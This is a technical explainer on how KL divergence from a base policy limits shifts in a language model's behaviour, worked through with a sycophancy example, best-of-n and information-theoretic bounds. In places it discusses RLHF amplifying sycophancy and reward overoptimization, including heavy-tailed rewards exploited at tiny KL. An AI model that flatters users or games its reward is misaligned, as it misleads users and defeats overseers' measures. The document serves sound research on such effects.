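# How far a behaviour can shift for a given KL divergence from the base policy

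## The base policy, the feature and the KL budget

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers who fine-tune language models use it to track how far training has moved a model from its starting version, and many penalise or cap it. Inequalities from information theory convert a cap on KL into a limit on how much the model's average behaviour can change.

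If a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its responses to some prompt, and further training moves it by a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, its rate of agreement can rise to at most a little over 39%, whatever the training method. The nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural ones, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Checking this limit takes only a few definitions.

### Policies and features

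A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated the resulting distribution over responses to a prompt as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. The base policy, P, is this distribution before the change being studied, and the moved policy, Q, is the distribution afterwards.

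Researchers choose which model to use as the base, and often pick one already trained on human-written demonstrations rather than the raw pretrained model. The base policy also depends on the sampling settings. Ziegler and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of their pretrained model, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and measured KL from that modified version.

A feature, f, is any number that one can compute from a prompt and a response, such as the response's length. Another example is a marker that equals 1 if the response is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. The average of this marker is the rate of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures sycophancy this way, by averaging a score for whether the response endorses the false belief that the prompt conveys. The shift is the feature's average under Q minus its average under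 P, so a rise from 30% to 39% is a shift of 0.09.

Later sections use a few statistics, all computed under the base policy. The variance of a feature is the average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation, sd(f), is the square root of that. A 0-or-1 feature with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the agreement feature has variance 0.21 and standard deviation 0.46. The covariance of a feature with a score is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when high values of one tend to come with high values of the other. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. If a scoring model's scores have standard deviation 1, and agreeing responses score half a point higher on average than other responses, the covariance is 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105 and the correlation is about 0.23.

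### What KL measures

KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q/P), where the average runs over responses drawn from Q. With only two outcomes, agreement and disagreement, a move from 30% to 40% agreement costs

KL(Q‖P) = 0.40·log(0.40/0.30) + 0.60·log(0.60/0.70) ≈ 0.0226 nats.

Moving to 39% takes 0.0184 nats and moving to 40% takes 0.0226, so a budget of 0.02 nats allows a move to about 39.4%. A real model has a vast number of possible responses, but sorting them into two groups cannot raise the KL. Any policy that agrees 40% of the time therefore has a KL of at least 0.0226 nats from the base policy, and exactly 0.0226 if the relative probabilities within each group are unchanged.

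KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Raising a behaviour from 1% to 50% requires a KL(Q‖P) of 1.61 nats, while KL(P‖Q) for the same pair is 0.64 nats. Training that reduces agreement from 30% to zero requires a KL(Q‖P) of 0.36 nats, but KL(P‖Q) is infinite because P still produces responses that Q never does. Conversely, KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q ever produces a response to which P gave no probability.

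OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls KL a "distance metric" in a footnote, which is harmless shorthand unless someone adds up KLs from successive steps. With a true distance, the direct route is never longer than a detour, but with KL it can be. Moving agreement from 30% to 40% takes 0.023 nats and moving it from 40% to 50% takes 0.020, but moving it directly from 30% to 50% takes 0.087, about twice the sum. A developer who measured each training stage against the previous one and added the results would badly understate the drift from the base.

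(All of this concerns one prompt and whole responses. Published figures usually average over prompts, and some count per token.)

### Two ways to push a policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give every response a score, the reward r. Training then raises the policy's average reward. With no restraint the policy can drift into text that scores highly and makes little sense, so developers usually maximise

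(average reward under Q) − λ·KL(Q‖P),

where λ is the penalty weight. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses near those on which the reward model learned to judge.

If training could set the probability of every response freely, the best policy would be

T(y) = P(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z, with β = 1/λ,

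where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exponential tilt, and β is the pressure. The proof is short. For any policy Q, the quantity to be maximised equals λ·log Z − λ·KL(Q‖T). KL is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, so the maximum is at Q = T.

In the running example, the reward is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β), so β = 0.44 raises the agreement rate from 30% to 40%. For small β, the KL divergence is approximately β² times half the variance of the reward.

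Real training only approximates the tilt. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for an artificial task in which a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. After two million training episodes, their policies were still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds also sometimes ended at quite different KLs. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted the weight during training to reach a target KL of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Those targets are hundreds of times larger than the 0.02 nats in the opening question.

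Best-of-n, the other common way to shift the policy, needs no training. It draws n responses from P and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward favours agreement, best-of-2 disagrees only when both draws disagree, which happens 0.7² = 49% of the time, so the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 51%. The KL is 0.096 nats, but most papers would report 0.193 because they use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely outcomes, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is roughly true of long free-form text.

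Pressure is the inverse of penalty weight, and papers use β for both. Ziegler and colleagues, Beirami and colleagues, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) all write β for the penalty weight, while Shapira and colleagues write it for the pressure. Ziegler and colleagues set their β to 0.1 for news summaries, which is a pressure of 10, so anyone who reads the 0.1 as a pressure understates it a hundredfold. Pressure also depends on the units of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure. Two pressures are comparable only if the rewards have the same spread under the base policy.

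### Where the question came from

Information theorists related KL to changes in averages long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. Their best-known result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the change in any event's probability to the square root of half the KL. Later results, known as transportation inequalities, cover unbounded quantities whose extreme values are rare enough.

Operations researchers came to the same mathematics because they worried that their model of a queue or a market was slightly wrong. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, asked how far an average cost could move if the true distribution lay anywhere within a KL divergence of η from the assumed one. For a cost that depends on a single random draw, the leading term of the largest shift is √(2·variance·η). With the variance of the agreement feature and a budget of 0.02, this term is 0.092,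 close to the exact shift of 0.094. Lam traced this kind of worst-case analysis to earlier work in robust control, economics and finance. Statisticians took it up as well. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) follows the economists Hansen and Sargent in studying how expected loss varies over all models inside a KL ball. *Robust information divergences for model-form uncertainty arising from sparse data* (2017) also uses the term "budget", presenting its bounds as an envelope for every perturbation within an "information budget".

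In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers plotted reward against √KL during RLHF training and got roughly straight lines. They suggested that this happens because a small change in the policy alters reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters KL in proportion to the square of that size. They also noticed a similar pattern in the 2020 summarisation results and, under "bolder guesses", speculated that the line might be an upper bound on reward.

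Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adopted √KL as their horizontal axis. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As policies optimised the proxy, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The proxy's own score seemed eventually to grow about linearly in √KL, although a straight line fitted the best-of-n data poorly. (The β in their formulas is a fitted coefficient for the decline and has nothing to do with pressure or penalty.)

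The guess about an upper bound is right when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated variance. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that the √KL ceiling on reward gain then follows from transportation inequalities. No training algorithm can exceed that ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof that the gain is at most σ√(2·KL) when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They add a second ceiling, which depends on how many human comparisons the reward model has learned from, so beyond some point a larger KL budget does not increase the gain.

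### Worst-case bounds and predictions

The 39.4% in the running example is a worst-case bound. It covers every policy within 0.02 nats of the base, including policies that no training run would find, and it holds whatever the reward is.

Predicting the shift requires knowing which reward the policy is tilted towards. If the reward is the earlier scoring model, which gives agreeing responses half a point more on average, a tilt of 0.02 nats takes a pressure of about 0.2. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a weak push, the shift is approximately the pressure times the covariance of the feature and the reward. Here that is 0.2 × 0.105 = 0.021, so the rate should rise by about 2 percentage points, to near 32%. If the reward model had scored agreement lower than disagreement, the same 0.02 nats would have lowered the rate.

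Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a comparable result, so a curve fitted to one method gives misleading predictions for the other, although a valid bound still holds for both. They warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, partly because a policy can increase its KL through changes that have no effect on reward, and partly because "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change behaviour substantially within a small budget. The largest possible change depends on the feature and the budget. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time and the budget is 0.02 nats, perfect targeting can raise agreement by at most nine and a half percentage points.

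For some features, a limit on KL does not limit how far the average can shift. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if a reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, so that extreme values are not very rare, then some policy achieves an arbitrarily large average reward at an arbitrarily small KL. That policy very rarely produces a response with an enormous reward. This cannot happen with a 0-or-1 feature, because no response can score more than 1.

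## How a small push moves a feature and what it costs in KL

When the pressure on a feature is weak, the feature shifts in proportion to the pressure, and the KL divergence from the base policy grows with the square of the pressure. Doubling the pressure therefore doubles the shift and quadruples the KL. Both relationships follow from the formula for the exponential tilt, and we can use them to predict the shift from the KL and some scored samples of the base policy.

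### How fast the feature moves

For a single prompt, tilting the base policy P by exp(βr) makes the average of the feature f equal to A(β)/Z(β). Here A(β) is the average of f·exp(βr) under P, and Z(β) is the average of exp(βr) under P.

Differentiating with respect to β puts an extra factor r inside each of these averages. A′/Z is then the average of f·r under the tilted policy, and Z′/Z is the average of r. By the quotient rule, the feature's average changes at the rate

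(average of f·r) − (average of f) × (average of r) = Cov_β(f, r),

which is the covariance of the feature and the reward under the policy tilted with pressure β. Shapira and colleagues prove this for every bounded feature. At β = 0 the tilted policy is P itself, so a weak push gives

shift ≈ β·Cov(f, r),

with the covariance now under the base policy. The next term is β²/2 times the base-policy average of (f − mean f)·(r − mean r)².

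If the feature is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so increasing β never lowers the average reward. This isn't guaranteed for other features, whose covariance with the reward, Cov_β(f, r), can shrink or change sign as β grows.

The covariance has to be computed within each prompt, because the tilt moves probability only among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores longer answers higher on every question, but also gives high scores to all answers to easy questions, and these answers are short. Length and reward may then have a negative covariance in a pooled dataset, even though optimising the reward would lengthen the answers. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the covariance within each prompt and averages the results over prompts.

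### What the move costs

For the tilted policy, log(T/P) equals βr − log Z, so the KL spent is

D(β) = β × (average reward under the tilt) − log Z(β).

The average reward changes at the rate Var_β(r), the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, and log Z changes at a rate equal to the average reward. Differentiating D therefore leaves only β·Var_β(r), and integrating from zero pressure gives

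D(β) = ∫ s·Var_s(r) ds, for s from 0 to β.

Near s = 0 the variance is about Var(r) + s·κ₃, where κ₃ is the reward's third cumulant, the average of (r − mean r)³ under P. It is positive when the reward has a long upper tail. The integral then becomes

D(β) = β²·Var(r)/2 + β³·κ₃/3 + …

The expansion of KL around β = 0 has no term proportional to β. KL is zero at β = 0 and never negative, so β = 0 is a minimum, where a smooth function has zero slope. The feature's average usually has a nonzero slope there.

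For the earlier move from 30% to 40% agreement under a 0-or-1 reward, the leading term gives a KL of 0.0205 nats. Adding the κ₃ term raises this estimate to 0.0229, and the exact KL is 0.0226. When the reward is normally distributed under P, κ₃ and all later cumulants are zero, so D = β²·Var(r)/2 is exact at every pressure.

### The square-root formula

Outside experiments on paper, people seldom know the effective pressure, but they often measure the KL. Solving D ≈ β²·Var(r)/2 for β gives β ≈ √(2D)/sd(r). Substituting this into β·Cov(f, r), and writing the covariance as ρ·sd(f)·sd(r), gives

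shift ≈ ρ·sd(f)·√(2D).

The units of the reward have dropped out along with the pressure. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, a small move cannot shift the feature by more than about sd(f)·√(2D), and ρ is the fraction of this ceiling that the push actually uses. (The next section gives the conditions under which the ceiling holds for moves that are not small.)

The table shows the results of these formulas at a pressure of 0.2 for the running example, in which agreeing responses score half a point higher on average.

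| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.105 |
| KL spent | 0.2² × 1² / 2 | 0.020 nats |
| Shift | 0.2 × 0.105 | 0.021 |
| Ceiling | 0.458 × √0.04 | 0.092 |
| Correlation | 0.105 / (0.458 × 1) | 0.23 |

These approximations are accurate at this pressure. If the reward is normally distributed within each group, with equal variance, the exact shift is 0.0214 and the exact KL is 0.0200.

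Most of the KL in this example doesn't change the agreement rate. Raising the rate from 30% to 32.1% requires only about 0.001 nats, or 5% of the total, if the relative probabilities within the agreeing and disagreeing groups stay the same. The other 95% comes from shifting probability within each group towards responses with other features that the reward model scores highly. In general, the minimum KL needed for a given small shift is about ρ² times the KL of the tilt that produces it, and here ρ² is 0.05.

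A reward also cannot shift several features by their full ceilings at once if the features are uncorrelated with one another under P. The squares of their correlations with the reward add up to at most 1, so a reward equally correlated with ten such features can shift each one by at most 32% of its ceiling.

Because the shift scales with the square root of the KL, tightening a KL budget reduces the shift less than proportionally. In the running example, halving the KL from 0.02 to 0.01 nats lowers the shift from 2.1 to 1.5 percentage points, or by 29%. Halving the shift requires cutting the KL by 75%. Even 0.001 nats allows a shift of 4.5% of a standard deviation, or about two percentage points of agreement, if the push is perfectly aligned with the feature.

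Because of this quadratic growth, the KLs from successive stages do not add up to the total. After two equal small steps in the same direction, the KL from the base policy is about twice the sum of the two stages' KLs, as in the earlier move from 30% to 50% agreement.

### Exact shifts for the tilt and for best-of-n

Shapira and colleagues also give formulas that hold at any pressure. The tilt multiplies the base probability of each response by the likelihood ratio L = exp(βr)/Z, whose average under P is 1. The feature's new average is the base-policy average of f·L, and subtracting the old average gives

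shift = Cov(f, exp(βr)) / Z.

This covariance is under P, so samples from the base policy are in principle enough to compute the shift at any pressure. But a few responses with very high rewards can dominate the average of exp(βr), and a modest sample may contain none of them.

For a yes-or-no feature with base rate p, let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) among responses that have the feature and m₀ the average among those that do not. The formula then becomes

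shift = p(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The rate rises if m₁ is greater than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. For small β, m₁ − m₀ is approximately β times the gap in mean reward between the two groups, so whether a weak push raises or lowers the rate depends only on which group has the higher mean reward. This is Shapira and colleagues' mean-gap condition.

They add that the amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is nearly certain, so that p(1 − p) is close to zero. Although true of weak pushes, this is misleading for strong ones, because the same formula implies that the tilt multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, however rare the behaviour is. With normal rewards and a gap of 0.5, a pressure of 10 multiplies the odds by about 148. This raises the probability of a behaviour from 1% to 60%, or from 0.01% to about 1.5%.

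For best-of-n, the formula contains the rank of the reward instead of its size. Let U be the reward quantile of a response, meaning the probability that a fresh draw from P scores no higher. Then

shift = n·Cov(f, Uⁿ⁻¹).

A response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score below it, which happens with probability Uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws can be the winner. As n grows, the weight moves to the top of the ranking. With n = 100, a response at the 99th percentile beats the other 99 draws with probability 0.37, while a response at the 90th percentile does so with probability 0.00003.

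In the running example with normal rewards, an agreeing response outscores a disagreeing one 64% of the time. Best-of-2 therefore raises agreement from 30% to 36.0%, with a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from the base policy. The square-root formula gives 36.5%, which is close even though best-of-2 is not an exponential tilt.

The proof assumes there are no ties for the highest reward. Ties are common with the 0-or-1 reward, and the formula gives a shift of 0.126 for best-of-2, but the true shift is 0.21. Counting tied draws as half below and half above corrects the result for n = 2.

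### Small moves from other causes

The identity shift = Cov(f, L) holds for any moved policy Q that gives probability only to responses P can produce, whether or not Q was derived from a reward. Then L = Q/P averages 1 under P, so the same two lines of algebra apply.

Evolutionary biologists know this identity as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. They think of a population in which each type i has a trait value θ and a relative fitness w, the factor by which its share of the population grows. As Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it, the change in the trait's average is

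Cov(w, θ) + E(w·Δθ).

The covariance is the part due to the types' changing shares, which biologists call selection. The other term is the part due to changes in the trait values themselves, which they call transmission. Here the types are responses, L is the fitness and f is the trait.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the equation for one training step of a language model. The transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the response, such as sycophancy, because the same response to the same prompt is equally sycophantic whichever checkpoint produced it. All features, as defined here, are traits of this kind. The term can be nonzero for a trait that researchers read from the model's internal activations, since training can change how the network represents the same text.

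Frank stresses that the Price equation is a notational description of change and makes no empirical claim. To predict a change with it, we need L, which is unknown before training. The prediction therefore relies on the assumption that training will act like a tilt towards the reward, so that L ≈ 1 + β·(r − mean r). Frank similarly notes that when a constraint stops the shares from following performance, the fitness w still describes the actual change but no longer equals relative performance. Neural networks have such constraints because all responses depend on the same weights, so training cannot adjust their probabilities one at a time.

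Once training is over, log L can take the place of the reward. Q equals P·exp(log L), so every moved policy with the same possible responses as P is an exponential tilt of P, with log L as the reward and a pressure of 1. For small moves,

shift ≈ Cov(f, log L) and D ≈ Var(log L)/2,

and the square-root formula follows as before, with ρ now the correlation between the feature and log L. It applies equally to supervised fine-tuning, to a change of system prompt and to random noise in the weights. A developer can estimate both quantities by sampling responses from the base policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

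The factor of two between the KL and the variance comes from another exact identity. If the feature is log L, its shift is KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q). By the Price equation, this sum equals Cov(L, log L), which is close to the variance of L for small moves. The two KLs are then nearly equal, so each is about half that variance. In this sense, *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) identifies variance in fitness with a symmetric form of KL. This match depends on the changes being small, and *The Price equation program* (2018) describes the general relation between selection and information for larger changes as an open problem.

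The same result holds in terms of a network's weights. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the KL of a small weight change Δθ as ½·Δθᵀ·F·Δθ plus a third-order remainder. F is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance matrix of the log-probability's gradient. To first order, log L is the dot product of this gradient with Δθ, so its variance is Δθᵀ·F·Δθ. The derivation uses KL(old‖new), the reverse of D's direction, but the two directions agree to second order.

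Physicists arrived at the covariance law by studying matter in thermal equilibrium, where the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. A weak outside force adds a small term to the energy, which tilts the distribution. Any measurable quantity then responds in proportion to its covariance with that term in the undisturbed system. This is the fluctuation–response relation, which predicts how strongly a quantity will respond to a push from its spontaneous fluctuations.

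Dechant and Sasa (2018), in *Fluctuation-response inequality out of equilibrium*, extended this reasoning to systems that are not in equilibrium. A perturbation of size ε shifts averages by order ε and produces a KL of order ε². They propose defining a weak perturbation as one whose KL is of order ε², and in that regime the shift of any quantity is at most √(2·KL·variance), the ceiling above. Their result also covers whole paths of a random process, and a response written token by token is such a path.

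Wang and colleagues use both traditions to forecast what happens when developers edit a reward model partway through training. The base policy is then the policy at the moment of the edit, and the predicted shift is a coefficient times Cov(f, Δr), where Δr is the new reward minus the old one. If training runs until it reaches the optimum, the coefficient is the pressure 1/λ. Early in training it is approximately the learning rate times the number of steps, and the penalty weight has no effect on it. For a push along one feature, they model the path between these regimes as

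(1 − exp(−ηλt)) / λ,

where η is the learning rate and t is the time since the edit. (Their paper writes β for the penalty weight λ.) With their usual weight of 0.005, the coefficient would level off at 200. Someone who measures the KL from the moment of the edit can skip this calculation, because the square-root formula does not contain the coefficient.

A feature's covariance with the whole change in reward also predicts shifts in features that nobody intended to reward. If longer responses tend to contain more headers, raising the reward for headers will lengthen responses. Estimating the value of each feature separately and adding up the results can miss such effects, and it also fails when the reward is not additive. Wang and colleagues found that deleting headers and bold text from a response lowered its reward by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028,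 but deleting both lowered it by 0.485.

### Where the approximation fails

The expansion in β requires β·sd(r) to be small. In the running example with normal rewards, a pressure of 2 raises agreement by 24 percentage points, and the linear formula gives a fair estimate of 21. At a pressure of 10, the formula gives a rise of 105 percentage points, which is impossible from a base rate of 30%. Ordinary RLHF can easily make β·sd(r) too large for the expansion. The KL targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set correspond to β·sd(r) of about 3.5 and 4.5 if the reward is normal. The linear formula is exact at any pressure if the feature and the reward are jointly normal, but a yes-or-no feature cannot be normal.

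When the reward is skewed, the expansion becomes inaccurate at much smaller values of β·sd(r). The ratio of the κ₃ term to the leading term in the KL is (2/3)·β·sd(r)·skewness, where the skewness is κ₃ divided by sd(r)³. Suppose the reward is 1 for a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1% and 0 for everything else. Raising the rate to 1% takes a pressure of 2.3. Because the behaviour is so rare, sd(r) is only 0.032 and β·sd(r) is only 0.07, but the skewness is about 32, so the κ₃ term is about one and a half times as large as the leading term. The exact KL is 0.014 nats, which gives a small-push ceiling, sd(f)·√(2D), of 0.0053, but the actual shift is 0.009. For the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied, Z is infinite at every positive pressure, so the expansion does not exist.

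The most serious failure is a change of direction. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three responses, whose base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The true probabilities that a user would find them acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is a weighted sum of this acceptability, with weight 0.6, and a spurious score of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, with weight 0.4. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third response has the highest reward despite being the least acceptable.

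Average acceptability is 0.743 under the base policy, and Gans shows that it falls to 0.4 as the pressure grows without limit. It falls even though acceptability covaries positively with the reward, with a correlation of 0.88 that would seem to make this an excellent reward model. The table gives average acceptability at pressures in between.

| Pressure | KL spent (nats) | Average acceptability | Value from ρ·sd(f)·√(2D) |
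|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.789 | 0.790 |
| 28.5 | 0.60 | 0.862 | 0.893 |
| 121 | 1.10 | 0.743 | 0.946 |
| Unlimited | 3.91 | 0.400 | 1.127 |

The pressures are so large because the rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.07. At first the tilt mainly moves probability from the second response to the first, and the square-root formula is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point. Once the second response has almost no probability left, more pressure can only move probability from the first response to the third. Acceptability peaks when β·sd(r) is about 2 and returns to its starting value at a KL divergence of 1.1 nats.

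Best-of-n reaches that point quickly because it ignores how narrowly the third response beats the first. Acceptability peaks at 0.844 at n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards it is lower than for a single draw.

A reversal can also go the other way. In an example by Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while disagreeing responses usually have a reward of 0 and occasionally a much higher one. If 1% of disagreeing responses have a reward of 5 and the rest have 0, weak pressure increases agreement, as the mean-gap condition predicts, but pressure above about 1.04 reduces agreement below its base rate.

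The rate of change is Cov_β(f, r) at every pressure, so a developer can detect a reversal by resampling from the current policy and recomputing the covariance. In Gans's example, the new covariance would be zero at the peak and negative beyond it. Samples from the base policy give much weaker warning of a reversal, because a developer who draws 16 responses to the prompt has a 72% chance of never seeing the example's third response.

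## The standard-deviation bound and the conditions it needs

The bound sd(f)·√(2D) comes from an approximation for small shifts, and a policy can exceed it. For example, raising the agreement rate from 30% to 40% takes 0.0226 nats of KL, at which the bound is 0.097 but the actual shift is 0.100. The excess is small here but much larger for some other features. A safe bound must also depend on something other than the feature's standard deviation, usually how heavy its tails are.

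### Cauchy–Schwarz and the chi-squared divergence

One inequality needs only a finite standard deviation. It starts from the identity shift = Cov(f, L), where L = Q/P and the covariance is under the base policy. Written out as a sum over responses,

shift = Σ P·(L − 1)·(f − mean f).

Split each P into √P·√P and give one factor to each bracket. The sum is then the dot product of two lists of numbers, √P·(L − 1) and √P·(f − mean f), and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The lengths are the standard deviations of L and f, so

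|shift| ≤ sd(f)·√χ²,

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the variance of L under P. *A self-consistent criterion for the range of validity of weakly driven processes* (2026) writes out the same steps for a physical system under a weak outside force. The inequality holds for moves of any size and for every training method.

The bound becomes an equality when L is a straight-line function of f. A 0-or-1 feature takes only two values, and any two points lie on a line, so equality holds whenever the relative probabilities among responses with the same value of f stay the same. In the move from 30% to 40%, L is 4/3 for agreeing responses and 6/7 for disagreeing ones, so χ² is 0.0476 and sd(f)·√χ² is 0.100, which equals the shift.

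*Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) derives the same result for populations of dividing cells by writing the change in an average as a covariance and applying Cauchy–Schwarz. It also compares the result numerically with the KL bound of Dechant and Sasa. Either bound can be tighter, depending on the two distributions.

### Chi-squared against KL

Developers measure KL, so it would be convenient to replace χ² with 2D. For small moves the two nearly agree, but the error can go either way:

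2D = χ² − (average of (L − 1)³ under P)/3 + …

If a few responses become much more likely and many slightly less likely, the cubed term is positive and 2D is smaller than χ². This happens when agreement rises from 30% to 40%. When agreement falls from 30% to 20%, χ² is again 0.0476 but 2D is 0.0515, so the ceiling is 0.104 and the shift of 0.100 is below it.

KL itself never exceeds χ². Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define χ² as the average of L − 1 under Q, while KL is the average of log L under Q, and log L is never more than L − 1. Because the logarithm is concave, there is also a stronger relation, D ≤ log(1 + χ²), or equivalently

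χ² ≥ exp(D) − 1.

Above about 1.26 nats, exp(D) − 1 is larger than 2D, so χ² is always larger than 2D and Cauchy–Schwarz cannot justify the ceiling for any policy.

Because χ² grows at least exponentially with KL, Cauchy–Schwarz is also nearly useless at the KL budgets of ordinary RLHF. At the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as a target, χ² is at least 402, so the bound on the shift is at least 20 standard deviations. If the reward is normally distributed under the base policy and the new policy is an exponential tilt by that reward, χ² is exp(2D) − 1, or about 163,000. The bound is then 403 standard deviations, while the reward actually shifts by 3.5. KL can give far tighter limits if something is known about the feature's tails.

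### The exact worst case

To find the largest average within a KL of D, Lam treated the likelihood ratio L as the unknown and maximised the average of f·L under P, subject to the average of L being 1 and the average of L·log L being at most D. The solution is

L = exp(f/α) / (average of exp(f/α) under P),

where α is chosen so that the KL equals D. This is the exponential tilt with the feature itself as the reward and α as the penalty weight. The worst policy for sycophancy at a given KL is therefore the one that KL-penalised training would reach if sycophancy were its only reward.

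The same problem appears in distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in some set, such as those close to a reference distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the search for the worst distribution "nature's subproblem".

For a small budget, Lam's expansion of the worst case is

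largest shift = √(2·Var(f)·D) + D·κ₃/(3·Var(f)) + terms of order D^(3/2),

where κ₃ is now the third cumulant of the feature, positive if the feature has a long upper tail. The first term is the familiar ceiling. In the running example, with a budget of 0.02 nats, the second term raises the estimate from 0.0917 to 0.0943, and the exact limit is 0.0940.

For the largest decrease, the first term changes sign and the second does not. The expansion then gives −0.0890, and the exact value is −0.0886. A feature with a long upper tail is easier to push up than down. The correction can be as large as the leading term, and it nearly is for the behaviour that rose from 0.1% to 1% in the previous section.

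Lam's proof requires the average of exp(θf) under P to be finite for all θ close to zero. The expansion is also an approximation that may be too high or too low, and it isn't guaranteed to be accurate at several nats.

### Limits that hold at every budget

A short argument gives limits without any approximation. Let M(c) be the average of exp(c·(f − mean f)) under P, and let T be the tilt of P by exp(cf). Substituting the formula for T into the definition of KL gives

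KL(Q‖T) = D − c·shift + log M(c).

The left side is never negative, so for every positive c,

shift ≤ (D + log M(c)) / c.

This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses KL as a maximum over functions. In *How biased is your model?*, Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017) minimise the right side over c and prove that the resulting limit is tight, meaning that some policy within the budget, Lam's tilt, reaches it. If the feature has a maximum and the budget is large enough to put all the probability there, the limit is that maximum. Applying the same argument to −f gives a limit on decreases.

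Every c gives a valid limit, so a poor choice of c only makes the limit looser. Dechant and Sasa point out that one can always use c = √(2D)/sd(f), which is the best choice when the feature is normally distributed.

The bound now depends on the feature only through M(c). For large c, M(c) is as hard to estimate from samples as the average of exp(βr) was. Gourgoulias and colleagues therefore replace it with upper bounds that can be computed from less information, such as the variance and the maximum. The versions below differ only in which upper bound they use.

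#### Sub-Gaussian features

A feature is sub-Gaussian with proxy variance σ² if log M(c) ≤ c²σ²/2 for every c. The limit becomes D/c + cσ²/2, which is smallest at c = √(2D)/σ, and so

|shift| ≤ √(2σ²D).

This is Mroueh's ceiling on reward gain. It looks like the small-move ceiling, but σ² here is the proxy variance, which is at least as large as the ordinary variance and can be many times larger.

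The two are equal for a normal feature, and the limit is then also exact. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(cf) moves its mean by cσ², leaves its variance unchanged and gives a KL divergence D of c²σ²/2 nats from the original. The size of the shift is therefore σ√(2D) for any c.

Hoeffding showed that any feature that stays within an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with a proxy variance of at most w²/4, so its shift is at most w·√(D/2). (The formula Gourgoulias and colleagues print for this case is twice as large as their derivation implies.) Suppose a grader scores responses from 0 to 10, and the base policy averages 7 with a standard deviation of 1. For a budget of 0.02 nats, Hoeffding's bound allows a shift of 1.0 point, while the small-move ceiling is 0.2. Hoeffding's bound is this loose because it must also cover a base policy that scores 0 half the time and 10 the other half.

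#### Heavier tails

Many features have tails heavier than a normal distribution's without being extreme. A feature is sub-gamma, with variance factor v and scale s, if

log M(c) ≤ vc² / (2(1 − sc)) for 0 < c < 1/s.

Putting c = u/(1 + su) turns the limit into vu/2 + D/u + sD, and minimising over u gives

shift ≤ √(2vD) + sD.

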